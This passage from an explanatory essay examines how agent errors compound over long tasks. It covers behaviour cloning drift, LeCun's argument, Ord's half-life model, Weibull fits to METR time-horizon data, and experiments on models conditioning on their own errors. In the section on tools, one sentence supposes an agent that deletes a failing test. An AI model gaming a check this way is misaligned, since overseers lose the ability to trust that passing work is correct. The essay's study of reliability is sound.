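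The recordings fit two different worlds, and the right correction in one is wrong in the other. In a simple version of the example, the expert never drifts sideways, so the recordings contain no sideways corrections. Copying the expert's forward control also cancels the effect that limited sideways drift. If *a* is the strength of the copy's own response to drift, each step multiplies the drift by 1.4 + *a* in one world and by −0.9 + *a* in the other. The drift shrinks in the first world only if *a* is below −0.4, and in the second only if *a* is above −0.1. With the best compromise, −0.25, the drift grows by 15% a step in both worlds, so a millimetre of drift becomes more than a metre after 50 steps.

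Several kinds of policy avoid this problem. Some commit to a sequence of actions without looking at the results, which gives the stable system time to settle. Robotics engineers call this action chunking. Others randomise between opposite corrections, or respond so differently to nearly identical inputs that they try both. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, ordinary behaviour cloning did worse than random control inputs, and its errors in use grew during training even as its errors on held-out recordings fell. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, did better, and chunking improved them further.

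Ordinary cloning also avoids exponential error growth if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around the ideal path, for example because someone added noise to the controls. The recordings then show how to correct drift. But if the system is unstable when left alone, there are tasks where no policy learned from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth.

### Which case is a language-model agent?

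The theory therefore gives several growth rates. Each rate in the table is a worst case, and the middle column lists what must stay constant as the run gets longer.

| Setting | Held fixed | Loss when the run doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only, accuracy known per step | Error rate in the expert's situations | Up to 4 times |
| Recordings and known dynamics | Number of recordings | Up to 2.8 times |
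| Practice with an expert, mistakes recoverable | Error rate in the copy's own situations | Up to 2 times |
| Log loss, shared policy, cost at every step | Number of recordings | Up to 2 times |
| Log loss, shared policy, pass or fail | Number of recordings | No increase |
| Smooth copy, continuous actions | Number of recordings | About 130 times, going from 100 steps to 200 |

An agent that writes code belongs in the middle of the table. Its actions are tokens, which it can get exactly right, so the exponential result for continuous actions doesn't apply. An agent that writes out motor settings as digits isn't exempt, because its rounding errors can grow in the same way. The coding agent also meets most of Foster and colleagues' conditions, since its pretraining used log loss, a single network handles every step, and most benchmarks score a run as a pass or a fail. But the people who wrote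 the training text varied in what they did, knew things the text leaves out, and made mistakes. Longer jobs also need more skill as well as more steps.

Reinforcement learning, like DAgger, trains the model in situations its own actions lead to, but no expert supplies the right action. The model may get only one grade for a run of 900 steps. None of the theorems above covers this kind of training. It directly targets the chance that the model's own run fails, for which the imitation theorems give only an upper bound, but it does so only for the kinds and lengths of job the model practises.

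Tools help keep errors recoverable. An agent can learn from a failed test or an error message that something is wrong while the mistake is still easy to fix, and it can try a command in a sandbox before using it for real. But *u* is defined on the assumption that an expert takes over after the mistake, and in an unattended run the agent has to make the repair itself. If it responds to a failed test by deleting the test, the run fails even though the task was recoverable.

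The trading firm can't choose how its agent was trained, but it has considerable control over *u*. If the agent works on a separate copy of the code, with every change saved, almost any mistake takes only a few steps to undo, and the expected loss grows roughly in proportion to the length of the job as long as the agent keeps noticing its errors. If the same model, with the same error rate, can overwrite the live client database and there is no backup, an early mistake can ruin the whole evening's work.

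## From error per step to a half-life for agents

Most forecasts of autonomy start from the idea that a long task gives an agent more chances to fail than a short one, without modeling an expert for the agent to copy. With a few assumptions, a single number is enough to predict the agent's success rate at every task length.

### Five premises

The argument assumes that:

1. a task is a chain of *T* subtasks;
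2. the agent must get every subtask right;
3. its chance of getting a subtask right, *p*, is the same for all of them;
4. success or failure on one subtask does not change the odds on any other;
5. nobody, including the agent, repairs a failed subtask.

The chance of completing the task is then *p* multiplied by itself *T* times:

$$P(\text{success}) = p^T$$

This is again the probability of an error-free run, with *p* = 1 − *ε*. Each of its premises is open to doubt when applied to real agents.

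Many jobs can succeed even if some steps fail. An agent looking for the cause of a crash, for example, can follow several leads and needs only one to work. If it has three independent leads and each has a 50% chance of working, its chance of success is about 88%, and more leads would raise it.

Whether every step has the same chance of success matters less for the formula than for how to interpret it. The trading firm's agent has a 50% chance of finishing its 900-step job if it gets each step right 99.923% of the time, but also if 899 steps are certain to succeed and one has a 50% chance. Cutting the job in half would give two jobs with a 71% chance each in the first case, and one certain job and one with a 50% chance in the second. METR's GPT-5 agent, which either always succeeded or always failed on most tasks of similar length, looks more like the second case. Length may then predict failure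 mainly because a longer job is more likely to contain something the agent can't do.

Failures can also share a cause. An agent that misreads the specification will get many subtasks wrong together. With ten subtasks and a 90% chance of success on each, the agent completes 35% of tasks if failures are independent, but 90% if the subtasks always fail together.

### LeCun's argument against language models

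The best-known use of the formula is an argument against autoregressive language models, which write one token at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. Yann LeCun, a machine learning researcher then at New York University and Meta, made the argument on 24 March 2023 at New York University's public debate *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* (2023). His slides for a lecture a year later, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), contain the details. Let *e* be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding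 Argument*, calculated that the chance of a correct answer falls to half after about 70 tokens if *e* is 1%, and after about 700 if it is 0.1%.

LeCun called one of the premises, that errors are independent, "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. By September 2025 his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Fridman asked whether training text, because it is mostly correct, might pull a model toward the truth. LeCun answered that developers can train a model to handle perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the remaining possible prompts are far too many to cover. His answer gives a reason to expect failures on unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't explain why a long answer to a familiar prompt should go wrong.

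The main reply is that a model can correct its errors. One commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* pointed out that a model writing out its reasoning can put down a wrong answer and then correct it. The chance of being wrong can therefore fall as the text gets longer, which the formula rules out.

Miranda proposed testing the formula against a model with two states, on course and off course, and some chance of getting back. If the text goes off course with probability *e* at each step and returns with probability *r*, the chance that it is on course after *T* steps is

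$$\frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^T$$

With *e* at 1% and *r* at 10%, this chance levels off at 91%, however long the text is. Without repair, it would be 0.004% after 1,000 steps.

Even with repair, the chance of success still decays exponentially, because some errors are permanent, such as a payment that can't be reversed. If an agent makes an error once in 100 steps and one error in 100 is permanent, a permanent error comes once in 10,000 steps on average, and the chance of avoiding one halves about every 6,900 steps instead of every 69. LeCun's algebra still works if *e* counts only the errors that ruin the answer and are never repaired. But then *e* depends on how well the model checks its work and what its tools let it undo, and writing one token at a time doesn't determine its value.

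The chance that any given token is a fatal error must also be very small for today's agents. If each of the trading firm's 900 steps took 500 tokens, an agent could make a fatal error on no more than about one token in 650,000 to have a 50% chance of finishing the job. Models probably make poor choices far more often than that, but most are harmless or get corrected.

A second version of LeCun's argument is much closer to imitation learning. The forum post quotes it from a commenter called Razied, who gives the example of a chatbot analysing a chess game and wrongly writing that the queen was captured. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the chatbot carries on as if the capture had happened, and its moves get stranger. Razied compared this to behaviour cloning and argued that a fix like DAgger's would need a collection of corrected mistakes many times bigger than the internet.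 The post replies that a model needs to learn only how to correct small deviations as they appear, and that human writing may contain enough of the underlying thinking to teach this.

Another comment in the discussion gives a mathematical version: if a model's probabilities differ at all from those of human writers, its texts become exponentially less likely to have come from a human as they get longer. The post replies that almost any two sources of long text differ in this way. One novelist would practically never write another's book word for word, but that doesn't make either book nonsense.

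Razied's argument is better than the slide's, but (1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup> doesn't express it. In the formula, the error rate stays the same after a false claim about the queen.

### Why small gains in accuracy look like large gains in autonomy

Razied also remarked that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat, yet would merely double the length of text a model can manage. But Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used the same algebra in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that the length grows exponentially if developers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals.

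To find the longest task an agent completes with probability *s*, set *p*<sup>*H*</sup> equal to *s* and take logarithms:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Step accuracy (*p*) | Errors per 10,000 steps | 50% horizon, in steps | 80% horizon, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 100 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it removes nine errors out of ten and raises the 50% horizon from 69 steps to 693. Progress down this table would look like repeated tenfold gains in autonomy on a chart of task length, but would seem to have stalled on a chart of step accuracy. These gains may come only from the agent failing less often at things it could already do.

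When accuracy is high, the 50% horizon is close to 0.69 divided by the error rate, so the same gain in accuracy adds more steps when the error rate is already low. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.1% adds about 8 steps, while raising it from 99.8% to 99.9% adds nearly 350.

The same sensitivity makes the formula a poor forecasting tool. If engineers watch an agent take 1,000 steps and see one error, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, so its 50% horizon could be anywhere from about 125 to 27,000 steps. Even this range assumes that all five premises hold. Sinha and colleagues assumed constant accuracy and no self-correction only for simplicity, and found in their own experiments that step accuracy falls as a run goes on. Longer jobs may also require harder kinds of steps, in which case *p* for a short job is the wrong value to use.

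### Ord's half-life

Nobody has to count steps to use this reasoning. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied it to METR's results by measuring task length in human working time. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each further minute of human work that a task contains, given that it hasn't failed yet. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and the result is the same kind of curve:

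$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

*S*(*t*) is the chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *h* is the half-life, the task length at which success falls to 50%. If the model is right, METR's 50% time horizon is the half-life. An agent with a half-life of 27 hours has about a 2.5% chance of failing for each hour the task would take a person.

In the half-life model, an hour's work has the same chance of success however it is divided, whether into six 10-minute subtasks or one of 20 minutes and forty of one minute. This is one explanation for why an agent that can do a day's work may not be able to do two days' work by doing a day's work twice. If it has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model gives a 162-hour task a one-in-64 chance of success, the same as completing six 27-hour jobs in a row,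 and well below the 18% from METR's curve.

For an agent with half-life *h*, the horizon at any success rate *p* is *h* × ln *p* / ln 0.5. This is the formula of Sinha and colleagues with hours in place of steps.

| Success rate required | Share of the half-life | 27-hour agent, half-life model | 27-hour agent, METR's curve (*β* = 0.86) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours |
| 90% | 0.15 | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours |
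| 95% | 0.074 | 2.0 hours | 53 minutes |
| 99% | 1/69 | 23 minutes | 8 minutes |

Beyond 99%, each additional nine of reliability (99.9%, then 99.99%) divides the horizon by ten. From these ratios, Ord also calculated that if the half-life doubles every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, and the 99% horizon about four years after. A shorter doubling time would reduce both delays in proportion.

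The choice of curve thus changes how much work a firm could assign at 99% reliability by a factor of three, and Ord's evidence for the exponential was modest. Ord drew exponential curves over METR's results for six agents and judged by eye that they fitted roughly as well as METR's curve overall, though better for some agents and worse for others. The exponential has one adjustable number and METR's curve has two, so Ord considered the exponential the more plausible starting point, but called for a formal statistical test.

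Ord checked the half-life model against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the original study, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. From the 50% horizon, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error. But METR reads both horizons off its own fitted curve, so the check largely compares one curve with another. The data were also thin enough that several quite different curves could fit them. According to *How to game the METR plot*, the agent succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but on none lasting two to four hours, a range with only six samples.

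Ord also cautioned that the hazard rate may be only roughly constant and that the pattern might not hold outside METR's tasks. It didn't seem to hold for METR's human professionals, who succeeded on about half of tasks lasting an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. This may be because people are better than agents at correcting their mistakes.

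The human curve may also be an effect of averaging over people of different ability, and averaging over tasks of different difficulty could distort an agent's curve in the same way. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks in a test suite and four hours on the rest. It completes 48% of two-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant hazard rate, it would then complete 5% of eight-hour tasks, but it actually completes 13%, nearly all from the easier half. The hazard rate therefore appears to fall over time, even though it is constant within each task.

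### Repeated chances to fail, without the drift

Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents are not very good at recovering from mistakes. The second inference doesn't follow from the shape of the curve. An agent that repairs 99 out of 100 errors also has an exponential curve if the unrepaired ones occur at a constant rate, but its half-life is 100 times as long as if it repaired none.

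The half-life model's link to imitation theory is weaker still. Both treat every step as another chance to fail, but imitation theory also includes distribution shift, which can raise the error rate after a mistake. The half-life model has no expert and assumes a constant error rate.

A pass rate doesn't depend on what happens after a fatal error, so even a perfect fit to the half-life model would not show that the imitation account is right.

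Drift does change the curve if the agent can survive its early slips, as a car can wander towards the kerb before hitting it. An agent might, for example, make a harmless slip about once in 1,000 steps and, from then on, have a 1% chance of ruining the run at every step. Its hazard rate starts at zero and rises because the agent is more likely to have slipped as the run goes on. Its 50% horizon is about 800 steps and its 99% horizon about 50, whereas a constant hazard rate with the same half-life would give a 99% horizon of 12 steps. Such drift should make agents do better on short tasks than the half-life model predicts. Ord has since concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that they do worse, although a mixture of easy and hard tasks could hide a rising hazard rate.

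## Whether agents' failure rate is constant

Ord stopped assuming a constant hazard rate in February 2026, after Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the rate change as tasks get longer. For an agent with a 27-hour horizon, a typical version of the new curve lowers the estimated 99% horizon from 23 minutes to less than a minute and a half. The curve may not show that agents become more reliable as they work, because METR's data compare different tasks, and a mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern.

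### A hazard rate that can change

Hamilton took the Weibull curve from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long patients live and machines last. In terms of the 50% horizon *h*, it is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

If the Weibull shape *k* is 1, the hazard rate is constant, as in the half-life model. Otherwise, each doubling of task length multiplies the rate by 2<sup>*k*−1</sup>. With a *k* of 0.6 the rate falls by 24% at each doubling, and with a *k* of 1.5 it rises by 41%. Car parts have a *k* above 1 because they wear out. Hamilton's example of a falling rate is infancy, when the risk is high, but babies who survive have many years of low risk ahead.

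Hamilton found a *k* below 1 for every AI model tested. The best models were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. METR's human professionals were at about 0.37, which means their failure rate fell by 35% each time the time spent on a task doubled. Hamilton's explanation was that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while an AI model has a higher background rate of random failure throughout.

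More powerful models had lower hazard rates overall, but their *k* was no closer to the human value. If *k* doesn't change as models improve, horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor, so the 99% horizon doubles whenever the 50% horizon does. But there may be too little data to show a link between *k* and capability. Hamilton warned that the fit estimates two correlated numbers from limited data, and that weak models fail so early that their curves are doubtful.

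A test by METR supports the same conclusion. METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted various curves to the remaining results, and checked how well each curve predicted the omitted results. The best predictor was a version of METR's own curve with a single slope for all models, so estimating a separate slope for each model added more noise than information.

The Weibull curve also fits no better than METR's. In Hamilton's comparison, each curve was the better fit for seven models, and METR's fitted slightly better in a joint analysis of all the models. The two performed similarly in METR's test too.

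METR's curve also has a falling hazard rate at the slope used earlier (*β* = 0.86), if we read it as a survival curve. For the 27-hour agent, the rate for tasks near the horizon is about 1.5% per hour on both METR's curve and a Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6. The two curves differ for very short tasks. One minute into a task, the chance of failing in the next minute is about 0.5% on the Weibull curve, 0.15% on METR's curve and 0.04% in the half-life model.

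### What this does to a 27-hour horizon

Ord changed his mind because *k* was significantly below 1 for every AI model. He put the typical value at about 0.6, the low end of Hamilton's range. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because the Weibull curve includes the half-life model as a special case and so can always fit at least as well.

The table shows the 27-hour agent's horizons on each curve and those of a hypothetical agent with the same 50% horizon but the human *k*.

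| | Half-life model (*k* = 1) | METR's curve (*β* = 0.86) | Weibull, *k* = 0.6 | Weibull, *k* = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 8.7 hours | 5.4 hours | 4.1 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 90% horizon | 4.1 hours | 2.1 hours | 1.2 hours | 10 minutes |
| 95% horizon | 2.0 hours | 53 minutes | 21 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 23 minutes | 8 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 1 second |
| Chance of completing a 162-hour task | 1.6% | 18% | 13% | 26% |

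For the same 50% horizon, an agent with a lower *k* succeeds more often on very long tasks and less often on short ones. As Ord pointed out, a lower *k* is therefore neither better nor worse in itself.

The trading firm's agent works six times as fast as a person. Under the half-life model, the firm could therefore give it tasks that take it about four minutes and still get 99% reliability. With a *k* of 0.6, the limit is only 14 seconds. The last column is a reason not to take such figures literally, because it implies that a professional who can do 27-hour jobs half the time fails one in a hundred tasks that take a second, which is surely wrong.

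Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve give nearly the same horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%, but that the gap grows to tenfold and then a hundredfold at very high success rates. Ord reported a twentyfold gap at 99%. The gap in the table is only five- or sixfold, and a twentyfold gap would need a steeper METR curve, with *β* near 1.1. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull curve because he found it more plausible in advance, but he concluded that nobody knows which curve is right and that 99% horizons are therefore very uncertain.

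We can estimate *k* from any two horizons. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, which implies a *k* of about 0.67. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the first version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, put 80% horizons at roughly a fifth of 50% horizons, which implies 0.70. Both values fall within Hamilton's range.

This is a weak check, however, because both horizons again come from METR's fitted curve. The *k* implied by the two horizons is always 0.82 times the slope *β*, so any METR curve with a slope below 1.22 will seem to confirm that *k* is below 1. METR warned that the two horizons are not independent estimates, and that an agent's 80% horizon can get shorter when the agent improves at tasks it usually fails. METR's 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's 80% horizon was also wide, from 8 to 65 minutes. With the 50% horizon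 held fixed, that allows any *k* from 0.4 to 1.5, including 1, which means a constant hazard rate.

Claude Opus 4.5 shows how little such checks can settle. It had an excellent 50% horizon but an average 80% one, so Ord expected its *k* to be close to the human value. Hamilton's estimate of *k* was instead similar to those for other models, which puzzled Ord, who suspected noise in the data.

### Long tasks are different tasks

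METR's horizon data record whether a run passed, but not when a failed run went wrong. The hazard rate "at four hours" comes from comparing four-hour tasks with shorter ones, not from tracking individual runs over time. A mix of easy and hard tasks can therefore make a constant rate appear to fall, as in the earlier example with two half-lives.

Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks have a constant hazard rate of 0.1 failures per hour and the other half have a constant rate of 1 per hour. The agent completes 64% of one-hour tasks, 48% of two-hour tasks and 34% of four-hour tasks. A Weibull curve through the first and last figures has a *k* of 0.62, close to Ord's typical value, although no task has a falling hazard rate. On four-hour tasks, the agent fails nearly all the hard ones, and 97% of its successes come from the easy half. Making the tasks even longer lowers the success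 rate relatively slowly, because the easy tasks have a low hazard rate.

Mixing tasks of different difficulty can even hide a rising failure rate. In the last row of this table, *k* is 1.5 within every task, and the agent's 50% horizon is 47 minutes on half of the tasks and 7.8 hours on the rest.

| Hazard rate within a task | Kinds of task | One hour | Two hours | Four hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
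| Falling (*k* = 0.62) | One | 64% | 50% | 34% |
| Constant | Two | 64% | 48% | 34% |
| Rising (*k* = 1.5) | Two | 67% | 49% | 39% |

A Weibull curve through the one-hour and four-hour figures has a *k* of 0.62 in all three rows. Reliably distinguishing the first row's 50% from the second row's 48% would take several thousand two-hour tasks, but METR's whole suite had 228 tasks of all lengths.

There is a general rule behind this. Let *r* be the hazard rate of an individual task at length *t*, and take averages over the runs that have not yet failed. The pooled rate then changes as follows:

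$$\frac{d\bar{r}}{dt} = \overline{\frac{dr}{dt}} - \mathrm{Var}(r)$$

The first term on the right is the average change within tasks. The second is the variance of the rate across tasks, which is never negative, so differences between tasks can only lower the pooled rate's slope.

Demographers have known about this effect since at least the 1970s. Frail people die first, so a population's death rate can fall, or rise more slowly, without any individual becoming healthier. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) applies the same point to Hamilton's and Ord's conclusions. It argues that time-horizon curves can't separate changes in the failure rate within a task from differences between tasks, though repeated runs can. It also notes that Ord's original essay mentioned the effect in a footnote.

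The effect weakens the argument that persuaded Ord. Hamilton's models all attempted tasks from the same suite, so their values of *k* are not independent evidence. If the suite mixes easy and hard tasks of the same length, every model should have a *k* below 1 even if no agent becomes more reliable during a run.

The suite does mix them. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance of success on every run, all six runs of a task would have the same outcome only about 3% of the time. On tasks near its horizon, all six outcomes matched about two-thirds of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 AI systems in their October 2026 analysis. Of the sets of repeated runs, 83% were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the chance of success depended only on task length and every run were independent.

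This is good evidence that differences between tasks account for part of the low *k*, but the hazard rate may also fall within tasks.

Mixing could also explain why *k* is lower for humans, because their results pool people of differing ability. METR notes that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task, which could make their success depend less on task length. Hamilton's explanation, that people correct their errors better, is still possible, but the value of *k* alone doesn't support it.

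How much the mix matters for reliability is disputed. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimated a separate difficulty for every task and calculated 80% horizons in two ways. The first is the task length at which an agent has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length, and the second is the length at which it has that chance on a randomly picked task. The second is about ten times shorter, because the hard tasks lower the average success rate more than the easy ones raise it. For one recent model, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the two methods gave about 110 minutes and 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

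Moss at first argued that METR's horizons were about ten times too long because they were for tasks of average difficulty. METR staff replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, so the slope already reflects most of the variation in difficulty. Moss withdrew the claim about average tasks but doubted that METR's method amounts to picking a task at random. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's model treated errors in the human times as real differences in difficulty.

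Recognising whether a job is easy or hard may help the trading firm more than fitting a better curve. In the example with two constant rates, the 80% horizon is 2 hours 14 minutes for the easy tasks, 13 minutes for the hard ones, and 26 minutes for the pooled data. A supervisor who uses 26 minutes for every job will interrupt the easy ones far too often and leave the hard ones alone too long.

### Other things that flatten the curve

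Errors in the human times also make *k* look lower than it is. If METR records a one-hour task as four hours, the agent's successes on it make four-hour tasks look easier than they are. If METR underestimates a task's length, the agent's failures on it make short tasks look harder than they are. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and researchers' guesses are less accurate. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January suite, according to its release note.

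METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. On a Weibull fit, correcting for noise shortened Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 39%, to 6 hours 49 minutes, and lengthened its 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 14 minutes. Those figures imply that *k* rises from about 0.50 to 0.66. METR stressed that the correction is very uncertain, but it suggests that noise can account for a substantial part of an apparent fall in the hazard rate.

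A few failures on easy tasks can have a similar effect. METR's curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so when an agent fails some of them, the whole curve has to become shallower, which changes the estimates for tasks lasting many hours. METR demonstrated this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, including those it actually failed. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours. The implied *k* rose from about 0.5 to 0.75.

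Human time may also be a poor measure of how long a task is for an agent. Suppose an agent needs only four times as many steps for a task that takes people ten times as long. A constant chance of failure per step then gives a *k* of 0.6 when we measure length in human hours, even if all the tasks are equally hard per step and METR times them perfectly. Length in imitation theory is the number of steps, so a *k* below 1 in human hours doesn't contradict a constant error rate per step.

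Nguyen and Fithian tested how well the time a task takes humans tracks its difficulty for AI. They used item-response theory, which exam designers use to estimate question difficulty and student ability together. Letting difficulty rise with human time along a flexible curve instead of a straight line improved predictions on all twelve of their measures. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so no single *k* describes the whole range.

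The flat stretch matters most for agents with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the flexible curve and the straight line gave almost the same success rates. But Nguyen and Fithian warned that there may be more flat or steep stretches beyond 30 hours, where METR's data stop. The estimates for a 162-hour task in the table above therefore assume that the relationship holds well beyond the data.

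METR considered the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizon estimates, ahead of the choice of curve. Changing the curve moved Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Removing the public tasks, which make up about 15% of METR's suite, reduced the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it had done very well on a handful of public machine learning tasks. When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained the model on the public tasks.

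### Why the 99% horizon is unknown

METR would have to count rare failures on short tasks to find out which curve is right at high reliability. For the agent with the 27-hour time horizon, METR's curve predicts a 1% failure rate on eight-minute tasks, and the Weibull curve with a *k* of 0.6 predicts nearly 3%. In 300 such tasks, the expected number of failures would be about 3 on METR's curve and 9 on the Weibull curve, which is just about enough of a difference to tell them apart.

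METR, too, estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 tasks in each band of task length. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure, so even a perfect score on 300 tasks would only just establish 99% reliability. Hamilton estimated that telling the two curves apart at a failure rate of 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

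Running a small set of tasks many times is no substitute for running many different tasks. If an agent nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given task, running thirty tasks ten times each gives little more information than running each once. METR asks for highly diverse tasks because a narrow set could miss the kind of task that would make the agent fail in real use.

Measuring a 99% horizon also requires tasks that are almost free of faults. If 2% of them are broken or wrongly scored, even a perfect agent will score no more than 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. The same faults would barely affect estimates of the 50% horizon.

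An agent may also be unable to reach some success rates on any task, however short. Both the Weibull curve and METR's approach 100% as tasks get shorter, but agents sometimes fail even trivial tasks. METR tried a version of its curve with a ceiling of 99.5%, inspired by research that puts human failure rates on trivial tasks between 0.5% and 1%. An agent with that ceiling has no 99.9% horizon, because it can't succeed that often on tasks of any length.

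## What happens after an agent makes a mistake

Imitation theory predicts that one error makes the next more likely. Pass rates can't test this, so researchers have to score individual steps.

An early error can spoil later work in two ways. The agent may start making worse decisions, as we would expect from distribution shift. Or it may take correct steps from wrong inputs, like a bookkeeper who adds correctly to a wrong total. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long data analyses, calls such steps cascade errors. Errors specific to long tasks made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi K2.6's, and cascade errors were the largest group among them. Cascade errors show that mistakes carry over into later steps, but not that they make the agent's later decisions worse. To separate the two effects, an experiment has to score each step against the state the agent was in when it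 took that step.

### Planting errors in the history

Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs 100 common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

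The first tests used open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance would have been 86%, but the models' accuracy on single turns fell as the run went on. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers or adding them when they had to do only one, but they struggled to do both while keeping track of the total.

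That fall could have come from the growing length of the text alone. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When the replacement answers contain no errors, any loss of accuracy since the first turn must come from length. If accuracy falls further as the share of errors rises, the errors must be causing the extra loss.

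Both effects appeared. Larger models did better on longer runs, and those with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were still nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history was free of errors. Yet their accuracy still fell steadily as the planted errors became more common. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to err because its own earlier errors are in its context. Since the experimenters chose the errors, the result can't be due to some runs being harder than others.

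The cause may differ from the one in the driving example, though. A car near the kerb goes wrong because the recordings contain few pictures taken there. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a language model with a context full of wrong totals may go wrong because it is good at prediction. If the text so far comes from someone who gets sums wrong, the most likely continuation is another wrong sum. This would explain why larger models, which are better at prediction, are also affected.

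A long run of steps isn't enough to cause a collapse. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes and found that they could keep a simple counter, adding 1 each time, though they had failed to keep the running total. The counter needs no lookup or two-digit addition, so the models make very few errors that later steps could condition on.

Hiding earlier errors from the model also helps. When Sinha and colleagues let a model see only its most recent turns, it kept going for longer, and the fewer turns it saw, the better it did. This suits a running total, where only the last figure matters, but an agent rewriting risk code needs to remember what it decided three hours ago. Asking models to recheck their previous total before each turn helped the Gemma models at first, but the checking filled up their context and they collapsed sooner.

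### Whether reasoning cures it

Most agents today run on reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning to write out a chain of thought before they answer. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 did not self-condition. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

There are two likely reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for getting the answer right rather than for continuing the text plausibly, and the software deletes the model's reasoning after each turn, so each new turn starts fairly fresh. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not have the same benefit.

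Later experiments suggest that this immunity is only partial. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models problems, each with a wrong attempt at it, and told them to check the attempt before writing their own solution. The table gives the average accuracy of four of the models across four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | No earlier attempt | One wrong attempt in context |
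|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

Qwen3-32B is from the family that was unaffected by wrong totals, yet it lost 16 points here. This is probably because a wrong proof suggests an approach to the problem the model has to solve, whereas a wrong total at turn 40 has no bearing on which number to add at turn 41. Cheng and colleagues found evidence of this in a number puzzle, where the models' new solutions resembled the wrong attempt in structure. Accuracy still fell substantially when the models were told in the prompt that the attempt was wrong. An agent is in the same position whenever a repair fails and it tries again with the failed repair still in its context.

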